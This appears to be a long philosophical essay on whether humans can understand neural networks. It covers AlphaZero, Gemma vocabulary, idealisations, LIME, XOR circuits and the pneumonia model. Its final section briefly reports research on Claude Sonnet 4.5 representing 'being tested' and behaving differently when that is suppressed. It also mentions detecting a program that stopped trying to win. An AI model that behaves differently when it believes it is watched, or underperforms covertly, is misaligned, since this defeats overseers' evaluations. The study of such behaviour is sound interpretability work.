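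In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Schut and colleagues conclude that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". The conclusion is reasonable, but the study cannot show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that the weaker program could not learn, and these probably included any alien ones. The study also does not establish that the players understood the concepts. A player who finds AlphaZero's move can draw the right conclusion in a similar case, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list, but Hills would also expect the player to be able to explain in their own words why the move is good.

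A concept that a world champion can learn may be far beyond most people, and the Principle of Explanatory Optimism does not specify which humans have to be able to understand a network. If only one grandmaster understood AlphaZero's play, a human would understand it, but everyone else would have to take her word for it.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think that people will need new vocabulary to understand AI. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. When researchers find a neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative, they call it a "sentiment neuron" and are tempted to assume that the network's concept of sentiment matches theirs. A new name would make them more likely to look for differences. Hewitt and colleagues add that a successful word must apply to many cases but still be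 informative, so a good vocabulary would also help people describe networks at a useful level of detail.

Researchers added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. They trained only the numbers that represent those words, so the model behaved exactly as before on prompts that did not include them. One new word meant something like "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. Gemma never produced an answer of the requested length in their test without this word, but often did with it. Another new word asked for variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a number chosen at random. Random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

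Both of these words convey a human concept to a machine. To go in the opposite direction, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma rate its own answers and trained a word to mean whatever distinguished its highest-rated answers from its lowest-rated ones. When they asked for an answer that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for one that was extremely not good, the average was 3.2. Asked for a "not good" response to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma declined on safety grounds. The researchers learned that Gemma tends to give its own refusals low ratings, but they could express that in ordinary English, so they did not gain a new concept.

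Giving a concept a name does not make it understandable, as "glemmish" illustrates, and Hewitt and colleagues agree. They argue that a useful new word has to refer to something just beyond what people already understand, drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that learners progress fastest on things they can do with help but not yet alone. New words can therefore help with the part of C_M \ C_H that people are able to learn, but not with alien concepts. They could also make long explanations shorter. The word "house" saves people from describing a house in full each time they mention one, and lets them form other words, such as "houseboat".

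Hewitt and colleagues also consider the optimistic objection that larger models will come to share human concepts because they keep getting better at human tasks. They reply that models which surpass people will probably have more concepts that people lack. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert Go players. They suspect that a general concept lay behind the move, and say that nobody has worked out what it was.

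Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a very long one. For a neural network this is certain in one sense, because the weights define all of its concepts exactly, using only arithmetic. So with enough time, people could apply the definition of even an alien concept to any case. They would be like a colour-blind person who can sort red objects from green ones with an instrument, but not by looking. The grandmasters learned to apply some of AlphaZero's concepts by looking, without a definition, so examples may succeed where a long definition is useless.

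A concept would be alien if no one could learn it from definitions or examples. Such a concept would be hard to recognise, because a researcher who cannot make sense of a feature does not know whether the feature is alien or her methods are poor. For example, the neuron that Cammarata now interprets as a detector of V-shaped contours looked like an arbitrary mixture for years.

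## Readable accounts that are inexact or false

People who cannot read the exact account of a network may still be able to write a rough one. Ana, for example, might settle on the rule that the chatbot refuses any request that names two chemicals and mentions combining them. Anyone can read and use this rule, but it has exceptions, and the process that produces the refusals may have little to do with chemicals. File F is exact but has not helped anyone understand the refusal. Whether the rule can help depends partly on whether a person can understand something through an account that is not true.

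### Whether a falsehood can help someone understand

Most philosophers hold that understanding why a particular event happened requires true beliefs. If faulty wiring burned down a house, an owner who blames an arsonist does not understand why it burned. Truth also seems to matter for understanding a whole subject. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, a student with a bad grade may say that she thought she understood the subject but evidently did not. If understanding required only coherent beliefs, her remark would make no sense, and two people who contradicted each other on every point could understand a subject equally well.

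The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks that science does not fit this picture. Scientists rely on idealisations, which are assumptions they adopt although they know them to be false. Physicists, for example, derive the ideal gas law by treating the molecules of a gas as if they never attracted or repelled one another. For N molecules in a volume V at absolute temperature T, the pressure p then satisfies

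pV = NkT,

where k is a constant of nature. No gas consists of such molecules. The assumption even conflicts with the rest of the theory, as Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding*, because a gas has a well-defined temperature and pressure only once its molecules have interacted enough to reach equilibrium.

Elgin argued in *True Enough* (2004) that a falsehood can serve its purpose if it gives people access to features it shares with the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a paint sample, which can show a customer what jonquil yellow is like even if it differs slightly from that shade. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007) she went further and allowed falsehoods among a person's central beliefs. A second grader who thinks humans descended from apes is strictly wrong, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that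 was not an ape. Elgin says the child still has some grasp of evolution, and a better one than a child who thinks humans did not evolve.

Her critics reply that physicists use the gas law without believing the false assumption behind it, and that a physicist who mistook the assumption for a fact would understand gases less well. This reply doesn't apply to the child, who believes the false claim she makes. A better defense of the view that understanding requires truth is that the child also believes something true, that humans developed from earlier animals, and that her understanding comes from this belief.

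Khalifa now takes a similar line about the gas law, though he once argued against it. *Non-Factive Understanding*, which he co-wrote, held that a false assumption can give an understanding that a more accurate assumption would not improve. The assumption about molecules keeps the calculation short and makes it obvious that the forces between them do not matter in a thin gas. It also helps physicists build new models. Liquid helium is very unlike a gas of particles that never interact, but treating it as one predicts that it will become a superfluid at 3.3 degrees above absolute zero. The actual temperature is 2.17 degrees.

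Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that physicists can learn the same things without the falsehood. A more accurate equation adds corrections for the forces between molecules:

pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

Here B depends on the forces between pairs of molecules, and C on the forces among three. For a mole of carbon dioxide at room temperature, B is about −123 cubic centimetres. At atmospheric pressure the gas fills about 24,500 cubic centimetres, so B/V lowers the pressure only half a per cent below the ideal-gas value. If the gas were compressed to a fiftieth of that volume, B/V would lower the pressure about 25 per cent below the ideal-gas value. Someone who uses this equation can see when the forces are negligible without assuming that they are absent. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the false assumption is a convenience, and that only the parts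 of an idealisation that approximate the truth contribute to understanding.

They also deny that being helpful is enough to give an account merit. They imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only by accepting a story in which gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The story helps these people, but it has no merit as an account of gases.

Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that the known examples do not show that falsehoods are valuable in themselves. Their treatment of the gas law also relies on a more accurate derivation that physicists can follow. With a large network, the accurate account might be F, which nobody can follow, so a readable falsehood might be the only way for people to begin to understand the network.

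De Regt would judge such a falsehood by its use, since he makes intelligibility the crucial condition for understanding. He can therefore allow that superseded theories still give understanding, a position de Regt and Gijsbers (2017) defend in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*. Einstein's theory of gravitation replaced Newton's, but physicists can still reason with Newton's, which closely fits most planetary motions. Khalifa can also credit these physicists with understanding, because Newton's theory is approximately true of the planets. He and de Regt disagree about a theory that predicts well although nothing in it is even roughly true, and a readable account of a network could easily be such a theory.

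### Simplified explanations as idealisations

Some tools for explaining AI systems are designed to produce readable but false accounts. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends these tools, using a method called LIME as its main example. To explain one decision, LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which parts of the input mattered.

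Suppose LIME is used to explain why the toy network, which returns the larger of two numbers, gave 7 for the inputs 7 and 4. Small changes to the 7 change the output by the same amount, and small changes to the 4 do not affect it. LIME's explanation would therefore be that the output equals the first number and that the second is irrelevant. This is right for inputs close to 7 and 4 but wrong for 2 and 9.

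Critics say that such an explanation is a rationalisation. LIME's weighted sum works differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers, so they think it gives people only "ersatz understanding". Fleisher grants both faults but points out that the kinetic theory of gases has them too. A biological model of how vampire bats could have evolved the habit of sharing blood with hungry neighbours departs even further from the facts, because it assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing.

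Fleisher's condition is that the explanation must be a well-supported model by the usual scientific standards, such as fitting the data and predicting new cases. If it is, its deliberate falsehoods are probably idealisations when they do one or more of the following:

- make the model simple enough to understand
- flag what makes no difference
- focus attention on one causal pattern

He concedes that current tools may often fail this condition. LIME and a rival method, SHAP, can identify different features as the most important for the same decision. His argument shows that a simplified explanation of a network can give understanding, but each explanation still needs its own support.

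Knowing when to rely on an inexact account is harder with networks than with gases. Physicists know when they can ignore the forces between molecules because they have a more accurate equation. A person who sees only LIME's explanation for the inputs 7 and 4 cannot tell how far she can change the second number before it affects the output.

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. According to *SIDEs* (2024), RIVM later removed the assumption because it overstated the farms' share of the pollution. Like Fleisher's idealisations, the assumption was a deliberate simplification, but it distorted what people wanted to learn from the model.

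*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) instead argues that explanations of this kind can give some understanding of a model as a subject matter, but not of why it behaves as it does. On stricter views, understanding why requires an account of how the model actually works, not just how it might work.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

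Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out how a network actually works, but their tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

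A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could instead check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR when they removed everything else. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

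They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activations and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. The search that began with circuits typically found 38 explanations in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer, and 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

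Philosophers often accept several explanations of the same thing. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, because different divisions suit different purposes. But Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, so most of their explanations compete.

However, each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR by itself. The 85 explanations conflict only if each is also taken to describe how the whole network computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require researchers to justify whatever they leave out. They also note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Their networks are far smaller than language models, where nobody has shown whether the problem is better or worse.

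### Labels that seem to fit

Some plausible explanations of larger networks have also turned out to be incomplete or entirely wrong. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite examples and mention two studies of the same task that proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms for what seemed to be the same model.

Readable labels for single neurons are easy to believe because a few striking examples seem to confirm them. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could appear to stand for one simple concept in one collection of sentences and a different concept in another. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL by checking whether each neuron responded to all the texts its description covered and no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the descriptions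 with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts.

These are early results, and labels may have improved since. Cammarata's more recent work on the same model suggests that better tools help, but it does not measure how well labels predict what neurons do.

How accurate a neuron's label appears depends heavily on the measure used. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 of the 100,000 words in a text, and its label picks out 50 words, 40 of which the neuron responds to. The label is wrong about 10 words that it picks out and 60 that it misses, so it is correct for 99.93% of all the words, even though it misses most of the words that the neuron responds to. A label that picked out no words would be correct for 99.9%.

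### People who overrate what they understand

A readable account can also mislead by making its readers too confident. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. Their ratings fell after they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device works. Ratings fell much less or not at all when the questions concerned facts, procedures or the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

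Later research extended the work to government policies and reported that people's opinions also became more moderate after they tried to explain a policy. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to replicate this in 2021, participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain, but their opinions did not become more moderate. The evidence that people overrate their understanding has therefore held up better than the evidence that explaining a policy moderates their opinions.

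None of these studies concerned neural networks. But a label such as "bleach neuron" is familiar, like the visible parts of a zip, and a reader may not notice how little she could say about what the neuron does next. Asking her to predict the network's answers would test her understanding better than asking whether the label makes sense to her.

### A rule that is right nine times in ten

Suppose Nora learns Ana's rule about chemicals, and the rule correctly predicts the network's response to 900 of 1,000 test requests, half of which the network refuses. Nora can take a second to predict how the network will respond to a new request, suggest a rewording, and teach the rule to a colleague. Carla, who has memorised F, can do none of these things, although F is right even where the rule is wrong.

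Philosophers' verdicts on Nora would depend on why her rule works. The rule might name what the network reacts to but omit some exceptions, or the network might react to something else, such as a style of question that people happen to use when they ask about mixing chemicals. The table gives the verdicts that seem to follow from each view.

| | Nora, if the rule names the real cause | Nora, if it only matches the answers | Carla |
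|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa | Understands to some degree | Does not understand | Does not understand |
| Grimm | Understands in part | Has only a coherent picture | Does not understand |
| De Regt | Understands, if the fit is good enough | Understands, if the fit is good enough | Does not understand |
| Elgin | Understands to some degree | Probably does not understand | Does not understand |

Elgin's verdict on the rule that only matches the answers is the least certain. She allows falsehoods if they share relevant features with the facts, but this rule matches only the results. De Regt's view is the most favorable to Nora, but her rule would still fail without warning if people began to ask about chemicals in a different style.

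Even if Nora's rule names the real cause, she does not know which 100 requests it gets wrong. A machine that can use F could look for a pattern in them. If it found that the rule fails when people use brand names instead of chemical names, Nora could add that exception and know when to trust the rule, as a physicist knows when to trust the gas law. If the failures had no pattern she could understand, she would still be wrong about one request in ten without knowing which.

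## What people lose if the only correct account is unreadable

Nora's rule about chemicals is worth having because it is usually right and she can use it without help. Suppose instead that every rule or summary people can read is wrong too often to be useful. File F is still correct, and a trusted program has checked it. Machine M uses the file to answer any what-if question about the chatbot in seconds, but no person understands the chatbot.

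People want to understand a network so they can predict what it will do, notice when it does the wrong thing, apply what they learn to other networks, answer to the people it affects, and add to human knowledge. Some philosophers think understanding is also worth having for its own sake. A correct but unreadable account serves some of these purposes as well as a readable one would, and others badly.

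### Predictions and guarantees

People can still predict what the network will do. Ana can use M to predict correctly whether the chatbot will refuse a nurse who asks which cleaning products to keep apart. If ARC's hopes for mechanistic estimates come true, she could also use M to find the chance of something too rare to turn up in tests.

People would also keep guarantees, because they only have to read what a proof establishes, not the proof itself. One network whose task is to return the largest of four numbers is guaranteed to be at least 95.3% accurate. Anyone can read that guarantee, but working through its proof by hand would take about thirteen months of nonstop work at one arithmetic operation a second.

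A guarantee is harder to write for a chatbot. Suppose engineers want a proof that it never explains how to make a poisonous gas at home. A program cannot check this until somebody defines "poisonous gas" and "explains", so the engineers list 500 pairs of household chemicals and define an explanation as any answer that contains certain phrases. M finds a proof, and the checker accepts it. The proof is sound, but it covers only the listed pairs and phrases, so the chatbot may still explain how to make a gas from a pair the engineers left out, or from three chemicals that are harmless two at a time.

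### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, the best network gave the higher risk to the patient who had died in 86% of pairs of one patient who had died and one who had survived. The figure for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weighted score, was 77%.

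Another program, less accurate than the networks, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the hospitals would have used the prediction to decide whom to send home, where a patient with asthma would have been in much greater danger.

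Nobody saw this rule in the neural network, but the researchers inferred that it had learned the same thing because it was trained on the same records. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as deleting asthma from the records, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received extra care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same falsehood about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

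Testing the network against the data could not have exposed the error. About 11% of the patients in one set of records died. Suppose that only 5% of those with asthma did, but that 20% of them would have died at home. A network that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma matches these records and any that the researchers held back for testing, because the same doctors treated those patients in the same way. More records of this kind would make the prediction look even better.

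Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that whether the pattern is right or wrong depends on how it is used. An insurer estimating how much money to set aside should treat asthma as lowering the risk, since its customers will get the intensive care, but a hospital deciding who gets that care should not. The same network would suit the insurer and endanger the hospital's patients, and F would be an equally correct account of it in both cases.

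By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that was about as accurate as the old networks. It adds up 56 terms, 46 for single facts about a patient and 10 for pairs of facts, and doctors can view each term as a graph or a coloured chart. It too had learned that asthma lowers the risk. It had also learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, though they say this needs investigation. Caruana believes the old network had learned the chest pain pattern as well, which would mean the researchers were right to worry about problems they hadn't identified.

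F and M could have revealed the problem with asthma. A doctor could have asked M how the predicted risk would change if a patient did not have asthma, and then asked the same about each of the other facts in the records. There were 46 facts, so this would have taken an afternoon, and there were only 1,035 pairs of facts. In this case, nobody would have needed to read any account of the network, but someone would have had to ask systematically and know enough medicine to be surprised by the answer.

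This method does not extend far. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days from 3,956 facts about each, which form about 7.8 million pairs. A chatbot's input is text, so there is no list of facts to go through. M could help by listing whatever most affects the chatbot's output, but if the list were in words that people know, they would have a readable account. Without one, they learn only the answers to questions they have thought of. The doctors in the 1990s had not asked about asthma, and they found the problem because they could read the rule.

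A machine with enough medical knowledge might have pointed out the problem itself, but only if it also knew that the hospital meant to use the predictions to decide whom to send home, and that the hospital, unlike the insurer, would be wrong to treat asthma as protective. People who cannot read the account have to rely on the machine to understand both the network and their purposes.

### Relying on what nobody can follow

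Some philosophers think that people can do perfectly well without following the process they rely on. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make the case for computer simulations, and say that much of it extends to other uses of computers. They start from Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person if she does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if, given her nature, she could not know them. Most large simulations are essentially opaque to human beings. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

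1. No person can follow every step of a large simulation.
2. If believing a result were justified only for someone who could follow every step, nobody would be justified in believing the result of a large simulation.
3. Researchers are justified in believing such results when they have good evidence that the simulation is reliable.
4. So following the steps is not what justifies them. Evidence from outside the simulation can do so.

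Durán and Formanek compare the problem to one in mathematics. Nobody can check every whole number, but mathematicians know that every composite number is a product of primes because they trust methods of proof that cover infinitely many cases at once. Julian Newman objects that opacity is only a sign of bad engineering, since well-organised software lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineers hide details on purpose. Programmers use components written by other people without looking inside them, and their work would be impossible if they had to look.

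The third step seems right. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast does not have to repeat the calculation first. But the conclusion is about belief, not understanding, so Durán and Formanek can agree that Ana does not understand the chatbot. They would add, correctly, that she is justified in believing M's claims about it.

They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The table applies each to the pneumonia network.

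| Source of evidence | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation (the program runs correctly and its results fit the world) | The network fitted the records, including records it had not seen |
| Robustness (the results survive changes in the assumptions) | Nothing wrong, unless somebody had thought to vary the care that patients with asthma received |
| A history of successes and failures | Nothing wrong until hospitals had sent patients with asthma home |
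| Expert knowledge | The error, provided an expert could see how the network treated asthma |

The network reliably predicted who would die given the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without that care. Durán and Formanek's argument justifies trusting a reliable answer, but it assumes that people have asked the right question.

The argument has a more practical version in medicine. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies people's moods is still uncertain. Theories have also misled doctors badly. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed as much tissue as they could, believing this would stop the cancer from coming back, until trials refuted the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of two vitamin supplements meant to protect them, and the researchers stopped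 early because more of them were getting cancer than in the comparison group. If careful tests protect patients better than plausible explanations do, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can read it may be choosing to let some patients die. The gap between 86% and 77% in the pneumonia study was large enough to make this a serious charge.

The trials that support this argument are much better checks than agreement with old records. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a treatment, so doctors' habits cannot distort the result. Researchers then count deaths or illnesses, the outcomes people care about. A trial of the pneumonia network would have sent some patients with asthma home, and some of them would have died there. Those deaths would have counted against the network even if nobody had suspected asthma beforehand.

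Even so, someone has to decide whose deaths to count separately. Suppose that doctors follow the network's advice for 1,000 patients and send home 50 who have asthma. At the rates supposed above, ten of the 50 die, when two or three would have died in intensive care. If the network's greater accuracy saves ten of the other patients, the trial will show fewer deaths overall and count as a success, and the harm to patients with asthma will show up only if somebody looks at them as a group.

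The researchers of the 1990s planned a trial but thought the neural network too dangerous to include, so the readable rule protected patients before any trial could. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to get better data is usually unethical, so a warning from reading a model may be the only one available in time.

Chatbots also change more than aspirin does, which weakens the comparison. Aspirin is the same drug it was in 1950, so decades of experience with it add up. Developers replace a chatbot with a new version every few months, and people keep finding new uses for it, so its past success may be little evidence of how well the next version will work.

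### Lessons for other systems

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used software to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The software tried thousands of arrangements of components and kept the ones that worked best. The resulting circuit was nearly perfect and used fewer components than any engineer would have. Some of the components had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them. Thompson experimented on it and found that it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. It stopped working when he copied the design onto another batch of components or when the temperature of the room changed. Nautilus tells the story in an article about neural networks.

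Thompson could have used a complete but unreadable account of the original circuit, with a machine to query it, to predict exactly how that circuit would respond to any tone and, if the account covered temperature, when the circuit would fail. But he learned something that applies to circuits he had never seen. A search for working designs may find ones that rely on accidental features of the equipment, so the designs should be tested on different equipment.

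People can also apply a lesson from one kind of system to another that seems quite different. Nautilus describes a network that answered questions about photographs, including whether there were drapes on a window. To answer that question, it looked at the bottom of the picture instead of looking for a window, and stopped if it found a bed, apparently because drapes and beds often appeared together in its training pictures. Someone who knows why the pneumonia models made asthma look safe will recognise the mistake. In both cases, the models relied on something that accompanied the answer in the data instead of the thing people cared about. That person might then look for the same mistake in a program that screens job applications.

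People cannot learn a lesson of this kind from F, because it describes one chatbot in terms they cannot use. M may have learned something general from producing F. If so, it could describe the next chatbot more quickly, or give engineers advice on training one, which they could test. The engineers would still get better chatbots, but they would not know why the advice worked, and they would have no understanding of their own to fall back on if M were unavailable or wrong. How much this matters depends on how easily people could replace M. They already depend on a few experts for most things, but experts can train their successors.

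### Answering for decisions

Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, once built a neural network for a large insurance company but could not explain it to the company. He also offered a less accurate set of readable rules. According to Nautilus, the company chose the rules, although its staff were mathematically sophisticated and every percentage point of accuracy mattered to them. Some customers, then, will give up accuracy for an explanation. The choice may have been a mistake, since intuitive rules are easy to trust too much.

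People affected by a decision have a stronger claim to an explanation than the customers who buy the system. Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia network after all and sends home a man with asthma, who asks why. His doctor cannot read F, but she can use M to find out what would have changed the decision. She learns that the network put his risk at 5% but would have put it at 11% if he did not have asthma. The man can immediately object that asthma should not lower his risk, and a competent doctor will see that he is right. A single what-if answer can therefore give someone grounds for a complaint, as long as it mentions something he and his doctor know about.

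If the network sends him home because his symptoms are glemmish, the answer is useless to him, because neither he nor his doctor can argue that being glemmish should not count against him or that his symptoms are not glemmish. His doctor can still take responsibility for using the network by showing him test results or pointing out that patients have done better on average since the hospital adopted it. The hospital owes him at least that much, but he asked about his own case, and he may not resemble the average patient.

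Hannon (2019), in *What's the Point of Understanding?*, offers a theory of why this feels like a loss. He proposes that people use the concept of understanding mainly to identify good explainers. Saying that a mechanic understands engines tells others whom to ask. By that test, no person understands the network, and M does not qualify for people either, because nobody can follow its explanation, though it might be an excellent explainer to another machine.

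### Knowledge that no human has

Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect machines to reach the frontiers of mathematics, the sciences and the humanities before people do. They think that by default people will become "epistemically disempowered" and live in a world built on knowledge that no human has. They connect this to the philosopher Edmund Husserl's complaint that the sciences had become so specialised that nobody had a unified understanding of science as a whole. They imagine a time when nobody understands the latest advances in even one discipline. They hope interpretability will prevent this, because if people can come to understand machines' knowledge, every advance by a machine can also add to what people understand.

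Nearly everyone already depends on knowledge they lack. Few people who take antibiotics could say how the drugs work, but somebody can, and a patient's daughter could study medicine and find out. She could also find that the accepted view is wrong. F would be different because nobody could teach it to her and she would have no way to begin learning it.

Knowledge also helps people decide what to ask next. When the doctors learned that patients with asthma did unusually well, they had reason to ask which part of those patients' care had saved them and whether other patients should get it too. Someone who had only the network's accurate predictions would not have thought to ask this. Machines could perhaps generate and answer such questions, and medicine would then improve without people knowing why. If people's health were taken care of, whether they had still lost something would depend on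 whether understanding has value apart from its uses.

### Whether understanding is worth having for its own sake

Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, reviews the arguments that understanding is worth more than knowledge. He first limits the comparison to understanding and knowing the same thing, since understanding why a feather fell to the left is surely not worth more than knowing that God exists, if God does exist. An example is the difference between understanding why a house burned down and merely having learned from the fire chief that the wiring caused it.

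Jonathan Kvanvig's work suggests one answer, that understanding satisfies a natural desire to make sense of things. When the pieces fit together, the person stops looking. Grimm points out that an astrologer may feel this satisfaction too. He suspects that people want to make sense of the world as it is, and that a feeling of having done so should not end their inquiries. He also wonders whether the proposal has things backwards, since people may want to make sense of things because doing so is good. If Kvanvig's suggestion is right, people who have only F will go on wondering about the chatbot. But a false account they could read would satisfy them just as well, so satisfaction is a poor measure of what they lack.

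Grimm's own answer is that a mind that understands reflects the world more deeply. He illustrates this with a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument. The tortoise grants the premises. It also grants that if they are true, the conclusion must be true, and asks Achilles to write this in his notebook as another premise. It repeats this endlessly and never sees that the conclusion follows. If the notebook were the tortoise's mind, everything in it would be true, but it would still be missing something about the world. Carla, who has memorised F, has such a mind. Grimm thinks that a person who grasps how things depend on one another has taken that structure into her mind, and that it is better to have a mind like that.

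Duncan Pritchard answers that understanding is an achievement, and that achievements are worth having for their own sake. A visitor to Chicago who asks a local the way to the Sears Tower gets a true belief, but the local deserves most of the credit. Understanding, Pritchard argues, always takes some work of one's own. Grimm objects that a fire chief can share his understanding of a fire with the owner of the house, who deserves little of the credit. Perhaps the owner deserves credit for grasping the explanation, though not for its truth. But in Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads a boy through a geometrical proof so patiently that even the boy's grasp of it seems to be mostly Socrates's doing. Much ordinary knowledge is an achievement too, such as a detective's knowledge, after months of work, of who committed a murder. Pritchard's argument therefore does not show that people who have only F lose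 something special, and they can also claim a considerable achievement in having built the machine that wrote F.

On Grimm's view, if M understands the chatbot then some mind reflects how it works, so people's ignorance leaves them worse off but not the world. Grimm's conclusion depends on assuming that deeper reflection is better, which is close to what he set out to show. He admits that there is more reason to doubt this kind of value than the practical kind. People want to know how things depend on one another because it helps them control events. Hannon would say much the same about explanations, though he thinks people also want them for purely intellectual reasons. He concludes that understanding is valuable but that knowledge plays more important roles in people's lives.

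We can test whether understanding is worth having for its own sake by supposing that M provides every other benefit. It predicts, warns, advises and explains itself to other machines, and people's lives go better than before. Many people would still want to know how numbers can hold a conversation, and would feel they had missed something if they died without finding out. This is some evidence that understanding is valuable in itself, but not strong evidence, because a desire can outlive its usefulness, as the desire for sugar has where food is plentiful. The loss would also be much greater for some subjects than others. The reason the chatbot refused one request is about as interesting as the feather, but how language can arise from arithmetic is one of the more remarkable things anyone could learn.

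### Full understanding or useful results

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have disagreed since late 2025 about which of these goods to pursue. In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now prefers to start from a practical problem, choose a test task that measures progress on it, and use the simplest method that works, which may just be reading a model's written reasoning. The team cited Anthropic researchers who found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested. They suppressed these patterns to see whether the model would behave worse when it no longer recognised a test, and did not need an account of the rest of the model to do so. Nanda's team thinks researchers who hold out for full understanding risk losing years in which partial understanding could have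 made models safer, and lack a dependable way to tell whether they are making progress.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious aim in the same month. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which answers only the questions the programmer thought to ask. With a proper debugging tool, she can watch the program run and may notice false assumptions she didn't know she was making. Gao also thinks a full understanding is more likely to apply to future models, which may be very different from today's. People who had only F would lose both benefits, because they could not notice what they had not thought to ask about and would have few lessons to apply to later models.

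The pneumonia study gives each side some support. The researchers found the problem with asthma without understanding the neural network, by using a cruder model trained on the same data, which is the kind of shortcut Nanda's team recommends. But they could not learn from the shortcut what else was wrong with the network, so they gave up the most accurate model they had. A test task is limited in the same way as the engineers' list of chemicals, because somebody has to choose it.

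ARC shares Gao's ambition but does not need a readable result. It hopes that a falling estimate would expose a chess program that had stopped trying to win. This would give people part of what the doctors got from the readable rule, since nobody would have to guess the reason for the change in advance. But people would still have to choose which number to watch, and in the pneumonia study the obvious one, the death rate in the records, looked fine.

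Gao has the most to lose if large models have no readable account, because he could not achieve his aim. Nanda's team could carry on much as before, and ARC would be satisfied with an account like F.
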